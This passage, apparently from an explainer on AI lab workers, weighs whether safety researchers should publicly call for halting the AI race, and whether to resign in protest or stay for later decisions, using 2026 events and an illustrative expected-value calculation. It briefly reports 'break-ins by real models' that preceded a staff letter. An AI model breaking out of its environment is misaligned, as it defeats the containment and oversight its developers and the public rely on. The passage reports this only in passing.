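Safety researchers disagree about how much it would change if a dozen respected people at one company said publicly that everyone, including their employer, should stop. Supporters of such statements think that asking governments to shut down the whole race is very different from saying that AI is risky. Some elected officials have noticed that company researchers rarely ask for a shutdown, and may conclude that the danger can't be so serious. Supporters also expect a dozen statements to make the view respectable inside the company, so that its leaders can eventually express it too.

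Sceptics of public statements by staff reply that famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton already give strong warnings, so a few less famous employees would add little. They prefer a memo or a comment in a company-wide Slack channel, which colleagues are more likely to see and which doesn't embarrass the company. A public statement could lead senior people to regard safety researchers as troublemakers, making it harder for the researchers to get their way on the technical decisions that staff can influence. The sceptics expect a company to stop approving interviews before it fires anyone, because firing someone could make them a martyr.

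Supporters answer that much of this fear is habit. One former researcher recalled being afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI even when he hardly cared about keeping his job. He suggested making statements so reasonable that firing someone for them would be obviously unjust. Honesty is also a concern, because a researcher who gives cheerful interviews about technical progress while privately wanting the race to stop may mislead the audience.

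The events of 2026 weaken the claim that staff statements can't attract attention. One sceptic had doubted that even 50 employees would sign a call for a stop, but more than 1,300 signed a much milder request in July. Coxon reached an enormous audience despite being less famous than Hinton. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said and kept his job at Anthropic, so *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) could report the criticism from someone still leading alignment science there.

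But events in 2026 also support the sceptics' view that people respond more to demonstrations than to brave statements, since both the letter and Coxon's posts followed break-ins by real models. A dozen researchers would probably achieve most by speaking soon after such an event about something they know first-hand. They would still face more personal risk than the sceptics predicted. Even if OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang for the reasons it gives, their public criticism didn't protect them.

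### Leaving in protest or staying for later decisions

Someone who resigns can usually do it only once, and gives up any influence over later decisions. Suppose a researcher expects to stay for two more years, contributes to four important decisions a year and has a 3% chance of improving each one. These numbers are invented. By staying, the researcher can expect to improve

$$2 \times 4 \times 0.03 = 0.24$$

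decisions, so leaving now would have to do at least as much good as improving about a quarter of one. If executives have started to exclude the researcher from meetings and the chance falls to 0.5%, the figure drops to 0.04, and even a modest public effect could justify leaving. The calculation treats all decisions as equally important. Someone who expects the company to decide next year whether to let AI systems build their successors has a stronger reason to stay until then, provided they will have some part in that decision.

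A researcher who resigns can also do useful work afterwards, as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt's careers outside the companies suggest, so a comparison of staying and resigning should include the next job as well as the announcement. Wiblin thinks the possibility of resignations gives staff influence even if they stay, because companies fear that employees will come to see them as the "bad guys" and be harder to recruit and retain. But the prospect of someone resigning becomes less believable if they keep finding reasons to wait for the next decision.

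An employee can guard against this by listing in advance what would make them leave and giving the list, without any confidential information, to a friend outside the company. The list might include executives restarting a dangerous run against the advice of the people monitoring it.
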